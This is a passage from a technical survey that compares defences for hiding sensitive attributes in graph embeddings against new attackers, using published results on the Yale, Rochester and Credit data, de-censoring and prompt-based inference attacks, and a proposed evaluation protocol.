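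The arguments against using these methods to hide S are stronger, at least if the methods are unchanged. Their losses can be low while S is still readable, because a column that the task classifier ignores doesn't harm fairness, but an attacker can still use it. The methods also mostly assume that S has two values, so they would need changes to hide an attribute like Yale's six class years.

Fairness methods also train for one labelled task, and an owner who knows that task in advance may not need to publish vectors. The owner could release the decisions, and an attacker who saw only those would have an advantage equal to the parity gap. For FairSAD on Credit the gap is 0.025, which would mean about 51 per cent accuracy if the two age groups were the same size. Releasing the 16 numbers as well would not help with that task and would give the attacker much more information. Equal rates on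 one task are little reassurance to an owner who wants vectors for many later tasks. Fairness methods are also subject to the trade-off in Liao and colleagues' theorem, because its simplest case applies to any predictions with equal rates.

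## How well the defences hold against new attackers

Most privacy defences have been tested only against attackers that their own designers trained. Each team chose its own network size, settings and attacker, which makes scores hard to compare across papers. Hu and Song (2023) reran several older defences under one set of conditions, which makes those defences easier to compare.

### APGE in two papers

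With the APGE defence in place, Li and colleagues' attack predicted class year at Yale correctly 56.8 per cent of the time. In Hu and Song's rerun, the figure was 67.9 per cent.

| Yale | Li and colleagues | Hu and Song |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers released per person | 64 | 32 |
| Attack on class year, no defence | 0.931 | 0.858 |
| Attack on class year, APGE | 0.568 | 0.679 |
| Status accuracy, no defence | 0.923 | 0.888 |
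| Status accuracy, APGE | 0.813 | 0.835 |

Even without a defence, Hu and Song's variational autoencoder exposed less sensitive information to an attacker than Li and colleagues' graph autoencoder. Li and colleagues' model took class year as an input feature and was trained to predict status as well as links. Hu and Song's was trained only to rebuild the links, added random noise and produced embeddings with half as many dimensions.

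The two teams also ran APGE at different strengths. Hu and Song adjusted each rival method's penalty until all of them had similar utility, which meant a milder setting for APGE. It lost about 5 points of status accuracy in their rerun and 11 in its own paper, which reported the 0.568. For each point of status accuracy lost, the attack weakened by 3.4 points in the rerun and 3.3 in the original, so both results may lie on much the same trade-off curve.

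On the Rochester data, the papers report similar scores for attacks on gender after APGE is applied, 0.636 and 0.630. The reductions differ, at 14.5 and 6 points, because the undefended scores were 0.781 and 0.690. Since a reduction depends on how much the undefended model leaked, an owner deciding whether to publish needs to know the remaining leak.

### Six models under the same conditions

Hu and Song attacked all the finished vectors with a new neural network. VFAE, an autoencoder designed for fairness, penalises a measure of dependence between the code and the sensitive attribute S. Hu and Song use the name GAE-MI for Wang and colleagues' mutual-information method applied to a graph autoencoder. Link scores are AUCs, and the rest are accuracies.

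| | No defence (VGAE) | APGE | GAE-MI | VFAE | DP-GCN | PVGAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale: links | 0.893 | 0.840 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.841 |
| Yale: status | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.840 |
| Yale: attack on class year | 0.858 | 0.679 | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.665 |
| Rochester: links | 0.929 | 0.892 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.907 | 0.916 |
| Rochester: class year | 0.882 | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.828 |
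| Rochester: attack on gender | 0.690 | 0.630 | 0.659 | 0.582 | 0.592 | 0.566 |
| Credit: default | 0.795 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.784 |
| Credit: attack on marital status | 0.666 | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.622 | 0.634 | 0.623 |

APGE and GAE-MI, which both train against a simulated attacker, were the easiest to attack on the Rochester and Credit data. That fits the worry that such training may not protect against new attackers, though Hu and Song had more reason to tune their own method, PVGAE, carefully than the methods they compared it with. VFAE did about as well as PVGAE on Credit and came within 2.2 points of it on the other datasets.

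The scores in GAE-MI's own paper came from the simulated attacker, and GAE-MI did far worse against a new attacker than those scores suggest. It lowered the new attacker's score by 11 points at Yale and 3 at Rochester. On the Credit data, marital status was easier to infer with GAE-MI (0.683) than with no defence (0.666).

That last result may be partly due to chance, since Hu and Song don't report how much the scores varied across runs. It also depends on the attacker, since a support vector machine scored only 0.650 on the same GAE-MI vectors. But a defence could in principle increase leakage, because GAE-MI's loss, like APGE's, rewards the encoder when the attacker it trains against is reliably wrong.

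### How much of each score is leakage

*Social Structure of Facebook Networks* (Traud, Mucha and Porter, 2011) analysed a September 2005 snapshot of Facebook at 100 American institutions, which includes the Yale and Rochester networks. For Rochester, it lists 2,040 women and 2,190 men, counting only the largest connected group of each sex. Always guessing "man" would therefore be right about 51.8 per cent of the time. About 330 of the network's 4,563 people are in neither group, but even if they were all men, that figure would rise to only about 55 per cent.

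The Credit data, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, code marital status as married, single or other. Of the 30,000 customers, 15,964 are single and 13,659 are married. The baseline from always guessing the most common class is 53.2 per cent, or 54.5 if Hu and Song merged everyone who isn't married into one class.

| Points above the majority baseline | Rochester gender | Credit marital status |
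|---|---|---|
| No defence (VGAE) | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| APGE | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| GAE-MI | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| VFAE | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| DP-GCN | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| PVGAE | 4.8 | 9.1 |

PVGAE removed about 70 per cent of the leak at Rochester but only a third of it on Credit. The 4.8 points that remain at Rochester are probably a real leak, since the standard error is about 0.8 points if the attack covered everyone and about 1.7 if it covered only a fifth of them. The baseline is less certain than these standard errors suggest, because Hu and Song dropped people with missing attributes.

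In Li and colleagues' own tests on the Rochester data, the attack beat the baseline by 26 points with no defence, by 21 after deleting the gender column, and by 12 with APGE.

The baseline for class year at Yale can only be estimated. Li and colleagues' support vector machine scored 0.514 on APGE's vectors, which lowers the earlier rough upper limit on the baseline from 57 per cent to about 51. Hu and Song's attack on PVGAE scored 0.665, so it beat the baseline by perhaps 15 points or more.

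Percentage reductions in raw accuracy obscure how much of the leak a defence removes, because raw accuracy includes the guesses anyone could get right without the vectors. *Dynamic Node Privacy Feature Decoupling Graph Autoencoder Based on Attention Mechanism* reports that its method, DU-GAE, cut raw inference accuracy by 25.5 per cent. PVGAE cut it by 18 per cent at Rochester, though it removed most of the leak.

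Traud and colleagues also measured how strongly friends share each attribute, on a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that all links join people with the same value. Gender at Rochester scored 0.076 and class year at Yale scored 0.483. With two groups of nearly equal size, a score of 0.076 means that about 54 per cent of friendships join people of the same gender. By the earlier formula, a majority vote among 73 independent friends would then be right about 74 per cent of the time, so a defence may have far more to hide than one would expect from such a low score.

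### When the simulated attacker scores 50 per cent

A simulated attacker lags behind the encoder, so it can do no better than chance throughout training while the embeddings still contain plenty of information about the sensitive attribute S.

The first clear demonstration came from text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a recurrent network on tweets for two harmless tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to hide the tweeter's race, gender or age. Their data were balanced, so chance was 50 per cent, and the simulated attacker ended up near chance in every setting. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets.

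| Task and hidden attribute | New attacker, no defence | New attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For sentiment and race, the simulated attacker scored 49.0 per cent. The new attacker scored 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on 166,000 tweets that neither network had seen. For gender, the defence removed only about a sixth of the leak.

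Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not removed the sensitive attribute even from its own training tweets, so the leak was not just a failure to generalise to new ones. New attackers that learned from 90 per cent of the training tweets scored between 58 and 64 per cent on the rest. The tweets that attackers classified most consistently contained rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group. People with unusual features might be the hardest to protect in a graph for the same reason, though nobody seems to have tested this.

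Strengthening the simulated attacker had mixed results. In the sentiment task, using five attackers cut the leak of race to 54.8 per cent, but using two raised it to 57.4, and with ten the model could not be trained on the main task. Wider attackers helped to hide gender and age but not race. With a weight of 5 on the attacker's loss, sentiment predictions fell to chance, much as link prediction did in GAL's strongest CiteSeer runs. Restarting the attacker from new random weights every few rounds, an obvious remedy when it lags behind, did not help.

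### Reading a censored vector

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that networks learn to recognise attributes that have little to do with their task, which they call overlearning. They trained a network to tell men's faces from women's, and a new classifier trained on its vectors identified race 62 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common race would have been right 43 per cent of the time.

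They then tried to hide the attribute in two ways: by training against a simulated attacker, and by using Moyer and colleagues' variational bound, which vGPF is based on. They also devised a stronger attack called de-censoring, which works in three steps.

1. The attacker trains its own network to predict S from raw data, such as photographs whose labels it knows.
2. It passes the same photographs through the defended encoder and learns a function that converts each defended vector into the corresponding vector of its own network.
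3. It trains a classifier for S on the converted vectors and applies both to the target's vector.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Hidden attribute | Commonest answer | No defence | Simulated attacker | Simulated attacker, de-censored | Variational bound | Variational bound, de-censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from faces | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Identity, from faces | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
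| Type of scene, from photographs | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

De-censoring converts a vector but can't add information about S, so its gains come from information that the direct attack didn't use. An ordinary newly trained attacker can therefore understate a leak too. For identity, the attack after de-censoring even did better than the direct attack on undefended vectors.

The variational bound held up better against new attackers. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to its penalty on all information about the input, which also damaged the main task more in most of their tests. Raising the weight on the term that targets S didn't reduce the leak in three of their datasets. They attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which dominated the other terms and kept information about the input in the code.

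An attacker who had crawled a graph's links and profiles could de-censor the released vectors by training a graph neural network on that data and learning to convert the released vectors into the network's own. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hu and Song tested their defences against this attack.

Song and Shmatikov also trained the gender classifier on faces of one race only. Its vectors still revealed race in 61 to 62 per cent of cases. The data had no examples of other races for a defence to train on. The graph defences likewise need labels for the attribute they hide. An embedding that hides gender may still reveal religion, and an owner who never collected data on religion can't train against that leak or measure it.

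### Erasing an attribute from finished vectors

Later work on language models has tried to edit finished vectors instead of retraining the encoder, an approach called concept erasure. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula for the smallest edit that stops any linear classifier from learning the attribute. The edited vectors must have the same average in every group:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z\,|\,S=s] = \mathbb{E}[Z]\quad\text{for every } s$$

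If the average vector is the same for every value of the sensitive attribute, no linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the vector and outputs the overall frequency p(s) of each value. At that classifier, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights for value s is p(s)(E[Z] − E[Z|S=s]), which is zero when the averages match. The loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is a minimum.

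The guarantee covers the classifier's loss but not every use of the vector. Suppose one coordinate is 1 or −1 for men and 3 or −3 for women, all equally often. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy learns nothing from it. But someone who labels everyone above 2 a woman and everyone else a man is right 75 per cent of the time, and a decision tree that also checks for values below −2 is always right.

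A graph owner can make such an edit with little compute and no simulated attacker, so it is a sensible baseline for defences that need more compute. It would probably not suffice on its own, because homophily tends to gather people into many small clusters, and a classifier that looks at the nearest labelled people can use those clusters even when the group averages match. Hiding S from every possible classifier requires bringing I(S;Z) to zero, and Liao and colleagues' theorem on lost accuracy then applies to the edit as to any other defence.

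### Attacks built on pretraining and prompts

Newer attackers train on a large amount of graph data before they attack the target. *Prompt-based Unifying Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, ProIA. The attacker first pretrains a graph network to pick out the important structure of a graph, then uses that network's output to adjust node features. It submits these adjusted features, called prompts, to the target model and trains a classifier on the target's outputs. The classifier also uses disentangling. It divides links among channels, as FairSAD does, which helps it isolate the links that relate to S.

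Wei and colleagues tested attribute inference on race in the bail data and region in Pokec-n, with three types of target network. Their paper reports accuracy and weighted F1, which weights each class by its size. Together, the two scores reveal the majority baseline, which is the result of always guessing the most common value. If a share q of people have that value, the baseline has an accuracy of q and a weighted F1 of 2q²/(1 + q). On Pokec-n, one of their simpler attacks had an accuracy of 70.71 per cent and a weighted F1 of 58.57 per cent, which almost exactly matches the baseline. On the bail data, another had 50.61 and 34.01 per cent, which also matches.

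| Target network | Bail (baseline 50.6): ordinary attack | Bail: ProIA | Pokec-n (baseline 70.7): ordinary attack | Pokec-n: ProIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 51.8 | 55.2 | 70.8 | 74.9 |
| GAT | 50.6 | 52.0 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 53.0 | 52.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

The ordinary attack barely worked, but ProIA found a leak of four to eight points on Pokec-n that the ordinary attack had missed. ProIA's gain over it was smaller on the bail data, and there was none with GraphSAGE.

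Wei and colleagues tested ProIA against one disentangling defence, Hu, Cheng and colleagues' DP-GCN, which they call PPGL. They plot the results but give no table, and write that on Pokec-n ProIA was powerful while the ordinary attack did no better than random guessing. The ordinary attack had hardly beaten a constant guess on the undefended model either, so we can't judge the defence from its failure. They did not test APGE, GAL, GAE-MI, PVGAE or vGPF.

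ProIA also assumes an unusual attacker, one who can influence the target model's training. In the published algorithm, the target model trains on the prompted features, and Wei and colleagues find that the attack makes the model overfit more. Someone who only downloads the finished embeddings can't influence training, but could still pretrain a classifier on other graphs. Song and Palanisamy's Taipan combines pretraining with prompts but doesn't use embeddings, so it doesn't test these defences.

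### A sound test

Li and colleagues varied the type of attacker and the number of labels it knew, but did not give it neighbours' vectors. Lin and colleagues used neighbours' vectors but compared methods at different levels of utility. Hu and Song tried to match utility but used only two types of attacker and no neighbours' vectors. A sound test would vary the attacker and the number of labels it knows, give it neighbours' vectors, and compare methods at the same level of utility.

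1. Train each defence at several strengths, with several random starts at each, and compare attacks only between settings with equal utility on every intended task.
2. Freeze the vectors and train new attackers of several kinds, including a linear model, nearest neighbours, a tree ensemble, a neural network larger than any simulated attacker, and de-censoring. Choose the best on held-out people and report its score on others.
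3. Vary the attacker's labels from a few dozen people to most of the network.
4. Repeat the attack with the vectors of friends and friends of friends added, and again with the links.
5. Report the majority baseline beside every accuracy, along with AUC, which can detect a leak that accuracy misses.
6. Report results for the most exposed people as well as the average.

Equal utility matters because a small difference in utility can hide a large difference in privacy. The methods Hu and Song matched for utility still range from 0.835 to 0.849 in status accuracy on the Yale data. If one point of status accuracy corresponds to about 3.4 points of attack accuracy, as it did for APGE, that range corresponds to nearly 5 points of attack accuracy, while the four best defences on Yale differ by only 2.2 points.

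The fourth step is included because monophily, which Altenburger and Ugander described, can let an attacker infer a sensitive attribute from friends' vectors even when it is hidden in the person's own vector. GAL's tests covered only one neighbour's vector at a time.

Average accuracy can also hide a group of people who are almost fully exposed. An attack that is right 57 per cent of the time on a balanced attribute could be right 95 per cent of the time for a tenth of the people and 53 per cent for the rest. Elazar and Goldberg found something like this in tweets. They trained the defended encoder ten times, with a new attacker each time, and at least nine attackers agreed on 946 tweets. The shared guess was correct for 776 of them, or 82 per cent, although a typical attacker was right only 56 per cent of the time. A real attacker usually has only one release, but can train many classifiers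 on it and act only where they agree.

It also helps to separate leakage that comes with the task from leakage a defence could remove. In some tests, Elazar and Goldberg made race or gender correlate with the task label, so that 80 per cent of positive tweets came from one group. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, so it gained nothing by predicting sentiment. At Rochester, an owner could balance the attacker's data by drawing equal numbers of men and women from each class year.

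Finally, the test has to cover enough people. With 850 people and a balanced attribute, the standard error of an attack's accuracy is about 1.7 points, so a true leak of 3 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Measuring accuracy to within one point, at two standard errors, takes about 10,000 people, more than the Yale network contains.
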